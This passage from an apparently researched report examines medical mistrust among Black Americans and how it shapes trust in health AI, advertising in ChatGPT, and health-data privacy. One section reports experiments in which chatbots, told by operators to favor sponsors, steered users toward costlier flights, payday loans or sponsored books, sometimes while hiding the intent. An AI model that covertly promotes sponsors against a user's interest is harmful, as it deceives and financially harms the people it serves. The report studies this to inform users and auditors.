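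Their survey answers were hopeful. Fourteen of the 18 (78%) expected more AI in medicine to reduce unfair treatment by race, compared with 44% in an earlier national survey. Fifteen would want AI in their own skin cancer screening, but only seven would want to use a mental health chatbot, and eight would not. Even in a group this interested in AI, acceptance depended on the task. The workshops can show how substitution makes sense to someone, but they included too few people to show how common it is.

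### When people expect discrimination

If people turn to AI to avoid unfair treatment, a reminder of unfair treatment should make AI more attractive. Bigman, Yam and colleagues tested this in four experiments during the COVID-19 pandemic (*Threat of racial and economic inequality increases preference for algorithm decision-making*, 2021). Participants imagined that they were severely short of breath and lived near two hospitals, both low on supplies. A doctor decided which patients got priority at one hospital, and an algorithm decided at the other. Participants rated which hospital they would go to on a scale from 1 (definitely the doctor's) to 5 (definitely the algorithm's).

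The first experiment had 1,060 American participants, about half Black and half white. Some first read that Black people made up 33% of Chicago's population but 72% of its COVID-19 deaths, and that white doctors tend to underdiagnose Black patients. Among Black participants, the average preference was 3.09 for those who read this information and 2.02 for those who didn't. Among white participants, the averages were 2.40 and 2.06.

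Black participants who read nothing about inequality leaned toward the doctor as much as white participants did. Black Americans score higher on average on mistrust scales, so if general mistrust were enough to make people replace doctors with AI, the two groups should have differed. They differed only after the researchers drew attention to unequal treatment, and even then the average Black participant was roughly undecided between the doctor and AI.

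The text in that experiment practically gave participants an argument against doctors. Bigman and colleagues removed that argument in a later experiment with 860 people. Some of the participants read only that Black, Latino and Indigenous Americans were dying of COVID-19 at three times the rate of white Americans. This time, participants had to choose one hospital. Among Black, Latino and Indigenous participants, 33% of those who read the information chose the algorithm, compared with 21% of those who didn't. Among white participants, the figures were 20% and 17%, a difference that could be due to chance.

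So two-thirds of the people with the most reason to worry still chose the doctor. The effect is also somewhat fragile, since in two of the four experiments it was no longer statistically significant when the researchers included people who had failed attention or comprehension checks. It did appear among 416 university students in Singapore who read about infections among low-paid migrant workers, mainly in those who considered themselves lower in social standing.

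One of the American experiments, with 483 people, also examined why the information had an effect. The information weakened Black participants' belief that patients should defer to doctors' authority, but the researchers estimated that this explained only about a tenth of those participants' shift toward the algorithm. The researchers also ran a planned test of whether lower trust in physicians explained the shift, and it did not. So a person may start to prefer an algorithm in a particular situation without becoming more mistrustful of doctors in general. For example, she may think that prejudice could kill her when the decision about who gets a ventilator is rushed.

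Later research supports the idea that how people explain inequality matters. *External attribution to economic inequality increases algorithm preference* (Wu, 2025) reports seven experiments with 961 people, including one experiment about health care. People who attributed economic inequality to external causes preferred algorithms more. Belonging to a disadvantaged group does not seem to be enough to produce this preference. In *Predictive Algorithms and Perceptions of Fairness* (Johnson and Zhang, 2025), parents generally rated algorithms as fairer than traditional methods for allocating help to school students, but their views of school counselors did not differ consistently by race.

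### An early choice between a doctor and an AI clinic

*Diverse patients' attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis* (Robertson, Woods and colleagues, 2023) reports a large experiment on the same kind of choice. The researchers surveyed 2,675 US adults in January and February 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT was released. Few respondents could have asked an AI about their health before, so the results are best read as a record of attitudes before such tools were common.

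Respondents imagined that they might have leukemia or sleep apnea. They could see a specialist or go to a clinic where a nurse would draw blood and an AI would make the diagnosis, but their insurance would pay for only one. After weighting to represent the country, 53% chose the specialist and 47% chose the AI.

Before adjustment for trust, Black respondents had 0.84 times the odds of white respondents of choosing the AI, a difference that could be chance. After adjustment for other characteristics and for how much respondents trusted their provider, hospitals and AI companies, the odds ratio was 0.73. The gap widened because Black respondents were more likely than white respondents to trust AI companies (57% compared with 49%), and people who trusted AI companies were much more likely to choose the AI. The 0.73 therefore compares Black and white respondents who trusted AI companies equally,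 which makes it weaker evidence of transfer than it appears.

Religion apparently helped offset that trust. Among Black respondents, those who considered religion important had less than half the odds of choosing the AI that the others had. In interviews before the survey, some patients said that God would work through human physicians. People can therefore prefer a human doctor for reasons unrelated to suspicion of AI.

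Whether people chose the AI had little to do with their trust in their own provider or in hospitals, and much more to do with their trust in AI companies. Each additional point of trust in a provider or hospitals, on a scale from −5 to 5, changed the odds of choosing the AI by 5% or less, while each additional point of trust in AI companies raised them by 29%. If mistrust of doctors strongly affected the choice in either direction, it should have shown up here.

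Robertson and colleagues also varied what respondents learned about the clinic. Some read that human physicians can be racially biased but that the makers had "carefully designed and tested" the AI to be unbiased. This had no significant effect on respondents overall or on Black respondents. Hearing from their doctor that the AI was more accurate than specialists raised the odds of choosing it by 48%, and the promise of a 45-minute interview with a trained counselor raised them by 27%. It made no significant difference whether the patient's doctor promised to explain the results and form a final opinion or the diagnosis and instructions would arrive online.

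The assurance about racial bias and the information in Bigman and colleagues' experiments both suggested that doctors might treat people unfairly. The results may have differed because Bigman and colleagues described actual deaths, while Robertson and colleagues asked respondents to accept a claim about the product. People can believe that medicine is biased without believing that a company has built something better. The man who spoke of "lip service" took that view.

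The survey also does not support assuming that all groups that have suffered medical abuse respond to AI in the same way. Native American respondents had 1.37 times the odds of white respondents of choosing the AI. Robertson and colleagues could not explain this, but they note that their Native American sample was small, and older and more conservative than the Native American population.

### Use without trust

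By 2026, surveys could ask about people's actual use of health AI instead of asking them to imagine it. In a survey by Word In Black, a network of Black news publishers, about 4 in 10 Black adults said they used AI for mental health advice, and many doubted that it understood Black experiences (Gore, 2026, *Black Adults Turn to AI for Mental Health Support, Survey Finds*). In another article on the survey, *WIB Report* (2026), Gore connects this use to poor access to care and says that the people turning to AI also fear racial bias in it.

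The 4 in 10 figure is probably not a reliable estimate for all Black Americans. The St. Louis American's *AI and mental health* openly invited any Black adult to take the survey, and people who already use AI or strongly object to it may have been more likely to respond. The finding that people use AI while doubting it is more believable than the exact percentage, because people with few alternatives would likely use a tool they doubt.

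Someone who asks a chatbot about her panic attacks because she cannot afford a therapist might still prefer the therapist, so she is not necessarily substituting AI for care she mistrusts. Another person with the same insurance might use the same chatbot because a therapist once dismissed her. A survey that only counts users would not distinguish between them, although they would react very differently if a cheap clinic opened nearby.

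More young people are also turning to chatbots for mental health advice. About 8.2 million nationwide do so when they feel sad, angry, nervous or stressed, according to BlackDoctor's *Black Youth Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Mental Health Advice*, which cites a survey led by RAND, a nonprofit research organization. The share was 13.1% a year earlier and is now close to the share who receive professional counseling. Nearly 43% of the users seek such advice at least monthly, and 63% have told no one.

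Some of them may stay silent because they are ashamed of needing help, and others because they expect adults to disapprove of the chatbot. Their silence therefore doesn't show that they trust the answers, but it does mean that nobody else is likely to notice when an answer is wrong.

More Americans think chatbots hurt people who use them for social and mental health support than think they help, according to the Pew Research Center report *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (Yam, 2026). Opinions differ by age and race. Participants in the Google workshops also showed that a person can welcome AI for examining a mole but reject it for emotional support, so an answer about one health tool is a poor guide to trust in another.

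### Harmful reliance

Heavy use of a tool that people doubt could make health inequalities worse. Parker and colleagues propose the term "harmful reliance" for a situation in which four conditions hold together:

- A population with worse health uses the tool more heavily than a better-off population does.
- The tool has a negative effect on well-being.
- The tool is less effective than traditional health care.
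- Better-off people have easier access to traditional care, use it more, or benefit more from it.

The first and last conditions make this a problem of inequality as well as safety. A bad chatbot would harm rich and poor people alike if both used it equally, but it would widen the gap between them if poorer people relied on it while richer people saw therapists. Parker and colleagues add this to the other ways new health technology can widen gaps, such as when well-off people adopt a useful tool first. Here the disadvantaged group adopts the tool first, and observers can mistake its enthusiasm for success.

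The second condition is the hardest to judge because it depends on what the person would have done without the chatbot. A chatbot that is worse than a therapist may still help someone who has no therapist, and that would not be harmful reliance. But if its reassurance keeps someone from seeing a therapist they could have seen, it has harmed them even if they enjoyed the conversations.

Several workshop participants foresaw this problem. One man thought that a chatbot could help people talk about things they told nobody else, but he also warned that it could become a "crutch". A woman feared that people would stop going to doctors, and that ChatGPT was only telling them what they wanted to hear.

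The surveys of use do not show that harmful reliance is happening, and none of their findings show whether users' health improved or worsened. The Word In Black survey covers only Black adults, so it cannot show whether they use chatbots more than white adults do. Of the four conditions, only unequal access to ordinary care has firm support. To test the others, researchers would need to compare use between groups and follow users' health over time. Parker and colleagues recommend this instead of assuming that high uptake in a disadvantaged community is good news.

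### Which circumstances favor each pattern

None of the experiments varied who supplied the AI. Robertson and colleagues varied the role of the patient's own doctor and found no significant effect, but that doctor would have handled results from Dr. Williams and from the AI clinic in the same way. The conditions that favor transfer or substitution are therefore mostly inferred by comparing studies that differ in many ways.

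Mistrust seems more likely to carry over to health AI when the institution a person mistrusts also controls the AI. Nong and Platt found their clearest results when they asked about health systems, and people who had faced discrimination had the most doubts. Mistrust may also be more likely to carry over when people expect the AI to have learned the same prejudices as doctors, or when staff they mistrust must act on its results. The evidence for that last condition is mainly one workshop participant's objection to the software that detects pain.

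People seem more likely to use AI instead of a doctor when they expect unfair treatment in a specific decision, think software would be less prejudiced, and can use the tool without involving the doctor they want to avoid. General mistrust alone does not seem to be enough. In Bigman and colleagues' experiments, most people still chose the human doctor even after reading about unequal deaths. Patients who have found a doctor they trust also have less reason to turn to AI instead.

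The same woman could therefore react to the foot app in different ways. If her clinic gives her the app and receives the photographs, her doubts about the clinic may extend to the app. If she downloads it after a doctor has dismissed her foot pain, she may value it as a second opinion but still wonder whether to trust the company that made it.

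## Why do people ask who made the tool and who profits?

A woman who wonders about the company behind a foot app may be drawing on her experience with doctors. Residents of the two subsidized apartment buildings talked at length about money in medicine before the interviewers asked them about the app.

### The interviews

By the time of the interviews, Baseman and colleagues had worked with residents of one building for about two years and the other for about three, visiting weekly or monthly to help them with their devices. They interviewed 17 people for 30 to 60 minutes each but lost one recording, which left eight interviews from each building. Fourteen of the 16 residents had type 2 diabetes, and the other two cared for someone who did. Most had Medicare, Medicaid or both. At least twelve had seen a doctor in the previous two months, so most were still seeking medical care.

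The interviewers asked first about the residents' own doctors, then about the causes of mistrust, and last about AI. In each building, they first spoke to the president of the residents' association and invited objections to the questions. After one leader objected, they used the Medical Mistrust Index only in the other building, and they report no scores. The residents' level of mistrust therefore cannot be compared with that of other groups, such as the men Malika's team surveyed with the same index.

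### "Money doctors" and drug companies

One resident said of a doctor who had made a diagnosis without even touching the resident's hand, "I think he's a money doctor." Another thought some doctors were "more interested in paying off college loans". A third had had a series of tests without getting an answer and suspected that they were "all about the money".

Residents also worried that doctors would do too little for patients who looked poor. One expected worse treatment "if I look like I come from the projects". Another trusted doctors "based on my ability to pay".

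Nearly all of them mistrusted drug companies or at least doubted the value of their medicines. One believed doctors got trips to Hawaii for giving pills to children. Another said neighbors took six to fifteen different pills, and that "we be the guinea pigs". *A systematic review and meta synthesis of barriers and facilitators* reports the same phrase in research on Black women's reasons for avoiding medical studies.

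Some residents judged doctors by whether they prescribed less. One had gone from ten pills a day to five under a new doctor and concluded that this practice was "not working for the pharmacy". This is a sensible test of a doctor's motives, since a drug company gains nothing when a patient stops taking its pills, but a poor test of whether the patient needed them. Another resident stopped taking all the prescribed pills. A doctor who apparently did not know this then said that things were going well. The resident took this as proof that the pills had been unnecessary, but diabetes can do damage for years before a patient feels anything.

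### Time, credentials and the body

Residents complained that clinics "rush you in and rush you out like cattle". One said an appointment lasted seven minutes. The resident who mentioned college loans still trusted one doctor, who sat down, talked and listened, and whose nurse called afterward to check. A busy doctor gives up something by staying longer, so the extra time is a believable sign of goodwill. A chatbot can answer questions all night at little cost to its maker, so its availability is weaker evidence that anyone cares.

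Some residents trusted a new doctor at first because of the doctor's training. Others waited to see whether they got better. One resident, who had a chronic condition that no doctor had relieved, asked how medicine could fail to help somebody "in 76 years". Another kept insisting that something was wrong after an x-ray found nothing. In *Adapting a Mobile Health App for Smoking Cessation in Black Adults*, Black adults who tried a program to quit smoking often judged the app's information in similar ways, by its source and by how well it matched their own experience.

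If a woman's foot hurts and the app reports no ulcer, she may therefore disbelieve the app, however accurate its makers say it is. She could well be right to have the foot examined. But diabetes can also numb the feet. Feeling no pain is then little evidence that her foot is healthy, and these are the cases where the app could help her most.

### Disagreement among the residents

Several residents thought patients blamed doctors unfairly. One said that people who ignore medical advice "can't blame them for losing a damn foot", and called mistrust "a mindset". Another described two neighbors in the building who had recently died. Both had been very ill and had not gone to a doctor, yet people said a doctor had killed them.

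The resident who told that story had also complained of a "money doctor". The resident who suspected trips to Hawaii had lost a spouse to diabetes after a series of amputations, "first the toe, then the foot, then the leg". That resident still strongly mistrusted the health system but was trying not to be bitter, and had begun to trust it more by taking charge of decisions. The same person was often both suspicious and self-critical, which a single mistrust score would not show.

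Residents with little mistrust often stressed that they could leave. If one doctor wasn't working out, they would find another.

### What they thought of the AI tool

Near the end, the interviewers asked residents to imagine a program that examines pictures of feet and "uses AI to help doctors find foot ulcers". The resident whose spouse had died said AI could reduce mistrust if people built it with good intentions, but expected somebody to start "some evil mess" with it. Another loved the idea of AI as long as there was no "nefarious intent". A resident who believed doctors want to help people was "all for" the program on the same condition.

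Other objections implied that developers could mean no harm and still fail people by working on the wrong problem. One resident thought companies were trying to make AI do everything, which would cause problems later. The resident with the chronic condition pointed out that astronauts could go to the moon and back while nobody had found a treatment that worked, and told researchers to "help people here!"

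Sixteen interviews can show what reasons people have and how those reasons fit together in one person's life, but not how common they are among Black Americans, or even in the two buildings. Baseman and colleagues note that people who manage to get into subsidized housing are used to dealing with institutions, so the interviews may have missed more isolated or more distrustful people.

The answers about AI are weaker evidence than the answers about doctors. Nobody had used the program, and opinions might change after it found or missed an ulcer. The question also described a tool that helps doctors, whereas a patient might use a foot app alone. Residents rated their trust in the program from 0 to 10, but Baseman and colleagues do not report the ratings. Before asking about AI, the interviewers had spent most of the conversation on whether doctors act in patients' interests and had read out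 a definition of medical mistrust. This may have prompted residents to think about the motives behind AI too.

### From a doctor's income to a program's advice

In the published quotations, residents talk about money when discussing doctors and about intentions when discussing AI. None says that a company's income would distort the program's advice. Baseman and colleagues make that connection when they ask who benefits from a tool and how this affects what it recommends. The reasoning is that if a drug company's favors can influence a doctor's prescriptions, whoever pays for software may influence its advice, because the people who write it need income too.

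People can reasonably infer that a tool's advice may favor whoever profits from it, but how strongly depends on how the maker earns money. For the inference to be strong, the maker must earn more when the user does one thing rather than another and be able to adjust the advice accordingly, and the user must be unlikely to notice.

Of the ways a health app might make money, a referral fee most resembles a drug company's reward to a doctor for prescribing. The maker of a foot app might, for example, earn a commission whenever a user books a particular clinic. A subscription gives the maker no reason to prefer one clinic or medicine, but it does give a reason to keep users on the app when they no longer need it. Under an employer or insurer contract, the customer is not the patient. An insurer that pays for the app saves money if the app prevents an amputation, but it may also save money, at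 least for a while, if the app persuades a patient not to visit a clinic.

People outside the two buildings also look for a profit motive. For *Users' Perceptions and Trust in AI in Direct-to-Consumer mHealth* (2025), Ryan, Hogg and colleagues interviewed 21 users of health apps in 2022, most of them in their twenties and about a quarter of them Black. One said consumers stop trusting a mental health app once they see that "they profit over us". But others found large companies such as Google reassuring, and several would trust an app more if a doctor recommended it, though that might not reassure someone who thinks the doctor earns a commission.

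*Poisoning accidents in young children* reports that Germans who tried an app about childhood poisoning trusted it partly because it had no ads and came from a public authority. So people can ask who made an app without having a history of medical abuse, though such a history may affect which answers reassure them.

### How ChatGPT makes money from health questions

ChatGPT is a useful case for examining the suspicion because people ask it about their health and OpenAI has published its advertising rules. In February 2026, OpenAI began testing ads with American adults on the Free plan and the low-cost Go plan. Plus and Pro subscribers don't see ads. Free users can turn the ads off, but then they get fewer messages a day.

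In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promises that ads do not influence the answers, and that it labels them as sponsored and keeps them visually separate. The company chooses which ad to show based on the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats and responses to ads. It also said that during the test it would not place ads near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics".

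OpenAI relaxed its promise about health topics in April, when it changed its rules so that it no longer blocked ads by default in conversations involving medical advice. Marketing Brew's *ChatGPT is making room for ads from regulated verticals* reports that a spokesperson confirmed the change and said the company was not widely including ads in medical conversations. OpenAI had said in February that it would expand the program as its safeguards improved, so the change did not contradict the announcement. But Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* pointed out that the announcement still contained the old wording in August, so a user who relied on it would have been misinformed.

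OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), updated on November 20, bans ads in conversations about a sensitive health condition of the user, a relative or a close friend. It also lists the kinds of American health advertisers the company may approve case by case, including hospitals, health insurers, and sellers of supplements, medical tests, wearables and health apps.

Under these rules, a woman who writes that she has diabetes and a sore on her foot should see no ad, but she might see one if she asks only which blood sugar monitor is best. The company decides based on the conversation's main topic and whether someone has disclosed a sensitive personal situation. A passing mention may not be enough to block an ad.

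Prescription drugs are not on the list, which should partly reassure people who worry mainly about drug companies. However, the list does include "disease awareness campaigns", which drug companies often sponsor in other media.

ChatGPT does show ads on commercial questions about health care. SE Ranking, a company that sells ad-tracking software, sent it about 50,000 commercial prompts in July and found ads on 29% of those it classed as health care. SE Ranking did not publish the prompts. Search Engine Journal cautions that the prompts were not personal health conversations, so the figure does not show that OpenAI broke its rules.

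OpenAI's help page for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT*, refers to "billable ad clicks", so advertisers appear to pay when someone clicks. OpenAI therefore earns more if users are interested in what advertisers sell. This gives the company a motive to match ads well. It may also give the company a motive to let answers lead users toward the ads, which it promises not to do.

The arrangement is also relevant to the residents' belief that people with money get better care. OpenAI says ads fund better free and cheap service, which may well be true. Still, the people who see them are those who cannot or do not want to pay more, and the older adults in the two buildings would probably be among them.

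Early in 2026, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health to a small number of consumers, along with a set of products for health care organizations (Devaney, 2026, *When patients ask AI first*). Anthropic responded with Claude for Healthcare. Someone who turns to a chatbot because they mistrust hospitals may not realize that its maker wants hospitals as customers.

### Do sponsors change what chatbots recommend?

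Chatbots will favor a sponsor if their operator asks them to. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated another team's experiments on ten openly available models and two older OpenAI models. They set up each model as an assistant on a travel website and told it the site had a sponsorship agreement with certain airlines. A user then asked for help getting to Mumbai. The model could offer a sponsored flight for $1,200 to $1,500 or a similar unsponsored one for $500 to $700.

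The ten open models recommended the expensive flight 47% of the time on average, with individual models ranging from 17% to 81%. The two OpenAI models averaged 53%. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rates fell to 1% and 0% respectively, so the models could identify the better deal. Asking for a table may work less well in health care. Two similar flights are easy to compare by price, but it is harder to know what to include when comparing a supplement with a prescription drug, or with no treatment at all.

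Another experiment by Maier and colleagues is closer to the situation of a sick person with few options. They instructed each model to promote payday lenders, which offer short-term loans at very high interest, and the user described being in financial distress. The open models promoted such loans in 96% of 1,000 trials and the OpenAI models in all 200. The researchers counted any reply that named a lender or this type of loan as promotion, even if it warned against it. After reading 30 replies, they estimated that the resulting error was below 2%, but 30 replies are too few to establish a rate that low. Still, a modest error would not change the result much.

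These experiments show that models often follow commercial instructions that go against the user's interest, but not that any company gives its health chatbot such instructions. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) argues that a general assistant has no reason to favor one merchant's revenue when a buyer is comparing brands. That argument is reasonable when the merchant pays the assistant's maker nothing, but less convincing once merchants can buy ads next to the answers.

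Real people also follow a chatbot's sales pitch. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book to receive, using either a search page or a chatbot running on one of five leading models. Without telling participants, they randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored.

| How participants found a book | Chose a sponsored book |
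|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% |

The difference between the first two rows could be due to chance. Moving sponsored books to the top of a list did little, but the way the chatbot talked about them changed people's choices. OpenAI's promise to keep ads out of its answers is therefore more important than its promise to label them. If the company keeps the first promise, its ads should resemble the second row more than the third.

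Users would have trouble telling whether a company had broken that promise. Only 22% of the people the chatbot tried to persuade noticed any bias, and only 15% did when it was also instructed to hide its intent. Researchers could send the same health questions to ChatGPT accounts with and without ads and compare the answers, provided the accounts used the same model. The researchers would also need to use the website or app, because most audits that go through a developer's connection do not capture what consumers see, a problem that *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) raises about product recommendations.

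A suspicious pattern in health answers can have an innocent cause. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), which examined how models recommend psychiatric drugs to different people, found that when models mentioned the antidepressant sertraline, they used the brand name Zoloft 35% of the time with patients and 17% of the time with clinicians. Patients are more likely to know the drug as Zoloft, which could explain the difference, and 447 of the 476 answers to patients that used the brand name also gave the generic name. Someone who mistrusts drug companies might still see a sales pitch, but the comparison was exploratory and provides no evidence that anyone had paid for the brand name to be used.

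### Does disclosure affect trust?

Baseman and colleagues want makers to disclose who funds a health tool and what they intend. Experiments on how such disclosure affects trust in health AI appear to be lacking. *Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities* (2026) includes a survey question on whether an AI that gives health advice should declare who developed it. But people can want that information and still not know how to interpret it.

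The e-book experiment is the closest test, and its results are discouraging. The warning and labels lowered the share of people who chose a sponsored book by less than six percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. They helped people identify the promoted books, but most people still failed to identify them. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) examined ads placed within a chatbot's replies, and *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) cites it as evidence that users can miss sponsored recommendations even when the chatbot discloses them.

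Salvi and colleagues also let participants trade their book for a dollar, once before they learned which books were sponsored and once after. About a third kept the book the first time. After the disclosure, that share fell by about five percentage points among people the chatbot had tried to persuade, and it fell just as much among those who had seen the warning and labels all along. They may not have realized the label applied to the friendly advice until someone told them.

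Choosing a free e-book is a minor decision, and the researchers did not select participants for their mistrust of medicine. A woman who distrusts the makers of a foot app might pay far more attention to a line about its funding than those participants did. The line could also raise a worry she didn't have, as the promise of fairness did for one of the people Lee and Rich interviewed.

OpenAI reported in March 2026 that its ads had "no impact on consumer trust metrics". It gave no figures and did not say whether the result held for Black users. It also had not yet relaxed its rule against ads near medical advice, so the result is weak evidence of how patients would react to a hospital's ad beside a question about their symptoms.

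An experiment could show people the same foot app and vary only its owner, such as a drug company, a hospital, a charity or a start-up that earns referral fees. If disclosing the owner works, people should trust the app less when the owner profits from a particular recommendation and more when it does not. A rise in average trust alone would not show that the disclosure works.

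## What happens to the data, and how does that affect trust?

The company behind a health tool often keeps what people tell it, so users who question the company's motives may also wonder where their information will go. They may fear that others will profit from it without giving them anything back, that private facts will get out, or that police, immigration or child welfare authorities will use it against them. These fears call for different protections, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

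Suppose the woman with diabetes tells a chatbot that her blood sugar was 240 this morning, which is high, and asks whether she should worry. That reading can pass from her phone to the chatbot's maker, to its contractors, and eventually to a buyer or a court.

### From the phone to the company

If she gave her clinic the same number, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) would protect it. This federal law limits what most hospitals, doctors' offices and health insurers can do with patients' records. It applies to certain kinds of organizations, not to health information in general. The maker of a chatbot, fitness tracker or diet app for the public is usually neither a health care provider nor an insurer, so HIPAA does not cover what its users enter. If the woman uploads a lab report from her hospital to the chatbot, HIPAA still protects the hospital's copy but usually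 not the chatbot's.

The exception is a company that handles data for a clinic or insurer. HIPAA covers that work, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) points out in its guidance for businesses that the same company may also sell an app directly to the public. Two women could therefore use nearly identical foot apps under different privacy rules because one got hers from a clinic and the other from an app store.

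Outside HIPAA, the main federal protection is a ban on deceptive and unfair business practices, which the FTC enforces. If a company promises not to sell a user's readings and then sells them, the FTC can take it to court. But the company decides what to promise, and it can promise very little. Some states require more. For example, Washington's My Health My Data Act generally requires a company to get consent before collecting health data beyond what it needs to provide its service.

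The company may also use her message to train future models. Most AI tools have a setting that prevents this, according to a doctor quoted in The Star's *Why many Americans are turning to AI for health advice* (2026), but users have to find it. Some companies have said they will not train on conversations with their health products, but that may not help someone who types a health question into a general chatbot.

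### Contractors and advertisers

An app's maker often hires other firms to store data or send bills. Many apps also contain code from advertising or analytics companies, which can send those companies information as a person uses the app. HIPAA Journal describes an older study in the medical journal BMJ, in which researchers simulated the use of 24 apps about medicines and found that 19 shared user data with third parties. *Your Doctor is Spying on You* (2025), an audit of 272 Android health apps, attributes insecure default settings, outdated encryption and unclear data sharing to inconsistent enforcement.

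A federal regulation, the Health Breach Notification Rule, covers many of these apps. It applies if an app keeps identifiable health information mainly for the user's own benefit and can draw it from more than one source. The rule probably covers an app that logs blood sugar and syncs with a glucose monitor, as well as a chatbot that connects to medical records and a watch. It is less clear whether it covers a chatbot that has only what the user typed.

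If someone obtains her unencrypted data without her approval, the company must tell her within 60 days and normally name whoever got it. A contractor that has a breach must tell the company, which then tells her. Fines can reach $53,088 per violation. Since July 2024, the rule has stated explicitly that a company commits a breach if it shares her data without her permission. Sending her medical details and her phone's identifier to an advertising network would be an example. But the rule still allows sharing she has agreed to, and the company notifies her of a breach only after someone has obtained her data.

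The FTC had already used the rule this way in 2023 against GoodRx, which offers discounts on prescription drugs, and Easy Healthcare, which makes an ovulation app. It alleged that both had passed users' health information to outside companies, including Google, without permission. GoodRx agreed to pay $1.5 million and Easy Healthcare $100,000 in federal penalties, and both accepted a ban on sharing health data for advertising. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit notes that the FTC cited both cases when it announced the amended rule. According to the National Law Review, regulators and private plaintiffs have also used older laws, including wiretapping laws, to bring cases over health data that HIPAA doesn't cover.

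The fear that a health app will share private details is therefore realistic. These cases also show that companies can be punished for sharing them, although $1.5 million is a small sum for a company of GoodRx's size.

### When the company is sold

If the company the woman gave her reading to goes bankrupt, it may sell its users' records, including hers, to pay its debts.

The genetic testing company 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025. In 2023, hackers had taken its information on about 6.9 million people and advertised lists of customers with Ashkenazi Jewish or Chinese ancestry. In June 2025, the company's co-founder Anne Wojcicki and a nonprofit research institute won the auction for its assets, including customers' DNA data, for $305 million. They bid nearly $50 million more than the drug company Regeneron and accepted new limits on how they could use the data, according to Bloomberg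 Law's *23andMe Co-Founder, Former CEO Wins Auction for Genetic Data* (2025). The sale closed that July. Customers who didn't want a drug company to own their DNA data avoided that outcome, but they had no vote on the buyer.

Character.AI is a closer parallel to a health chatbot because some young users treated its characters as therapists. The company filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) reports that the company argued its privacy policy already allowed it to transfer users' data. The Justice Department's bankruptcy watchdog, 39 states and Washington, D.C. asked for an independent privacy ombudsman to advise the court. The judge encouraged the company to consider one but did not require it.

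A larger group of 42 state attorneys general later objected to the sale, arguing that the company had promised users never to sell their data (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say*). By their count, the data covers more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million belonging to minors.

For a while, users could not find out who wanted to buy their chats. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026) reports that the company chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the opening bidder one day after the LLC was incorporated, and tried to keep the bidder's backers secret. The company named the investment firm Octave Advisors only after the judge made this a condition.

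Smirks and Pangs won Character.ai's auction with a bid of more than $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Character.ai denies that this is a sale "to a data buyer", saying that the new owner will keep running the service and users will keep their chat histories. It also says no accounts or data of users under 18 will transfer. As of December 5, the sale still needed court approval, with a hearing scheduled for December 7 and 8.

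Character.ai's original sale deal depended on moving users' chats to the new owner without asking for consent again, according to Rijo (2026) in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*. A new owner could hardly run the service without the chats, but people who confided in one company would have their chats held by another. Someone choosing a health chatbot can check whether its privacy policy allows a transfer in a sale or bankruptcy, since a promise like "We never sell your data" may not rule that out.

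### When a court or agency wants the data

A lawsuit can also stop a company from deleting conversations. In 2025, in a copyright case that The New York Times and others had brought, a federal court ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The order ended that September. It wasn't about health, but it would have applied to a question about blood sugar that a user had deleted.

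Police can obtain private messages with a warrant. In a 2022 abortion case in Nebraska, they obtained Facebook messages between a mother and her teenage daughter and used them as evidence. A blood sugar reading is unlikely to interest the police, but a message about pregnancy or drug use might. Some new mothers also hide depression because they fear child protective services.

The largest recent case concerns immigrants on Medicaid. In June 2025, federal health officials gave Medicaid records to the Department of Homeland Security. A formal agreement the next month gave Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) access to databases covering more than 78 million people, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of California v. U.S. Department of Health and Human Services*. The Economic Policy Institute's *HHS shares personal information on Medicaid recipients with immigration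 enforcement agency* notes that people enrolling in Medicaid had been explicitly told that immigration officers would not use their information.

More than 20 states sued over the sharing of their Medicaid data with ICE. Judge Vince Chhabria stopped the sharing in August 2025 because the agencies had not properly explained the change of policy. In December, after they had done so, he allowed health officials to give ICE the address, phone number, date of birth, immigration status and Medicaid ID of immigrants living in the country illegally, as Axios reported in *Trump administration can share certain Medicaid information with ICE, judge rules* (2025). He blocked broader sharing. These limits protect only data from the states that sued.

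The officials did not keep to the limits. In January 2026, they sent ICE a file on millions of people, including some in the country legally. ICE passed it to Palantir, a data analytics company whose app shows agents the addresses of people they may deport. *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (Joffe-Block, 2026) reports that Chhabria paused the sharing in May, but health officials then sent the same file again by mistake. ICE deleted it, but a day later found that half a dozen of its users still had copies from January. An ICE official said that the agency had not used the second file for law enforcement, and that he could not be sure every copy was gone.

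On September 3, Judge Chhabria ruled that ICE cannot have the Medicaid data of immigrants with valid visas. He told both sides to work out protections for others who are in the country lawfully but temporarily, according to Becker's *California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data*. In New York, another federal judge refused to block a plan to share aid recipients' information with Homeland Security and other agencies, because the nonprofits challenging it had not shown irreparable harm, according to Law360's *NY Judge Won't Block HHS Sharing Of Aid Recipients' Info*.

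An immigrant without legal status is therefore right to fear that enrolling in Medicaid could help ICE find her. Citizens and legal residents have less to fear, but the January file shows that a court order does not fully protect people's data. The data the judge let ICE have excludes diagnoses but includes addresses, which are enough to find someone.

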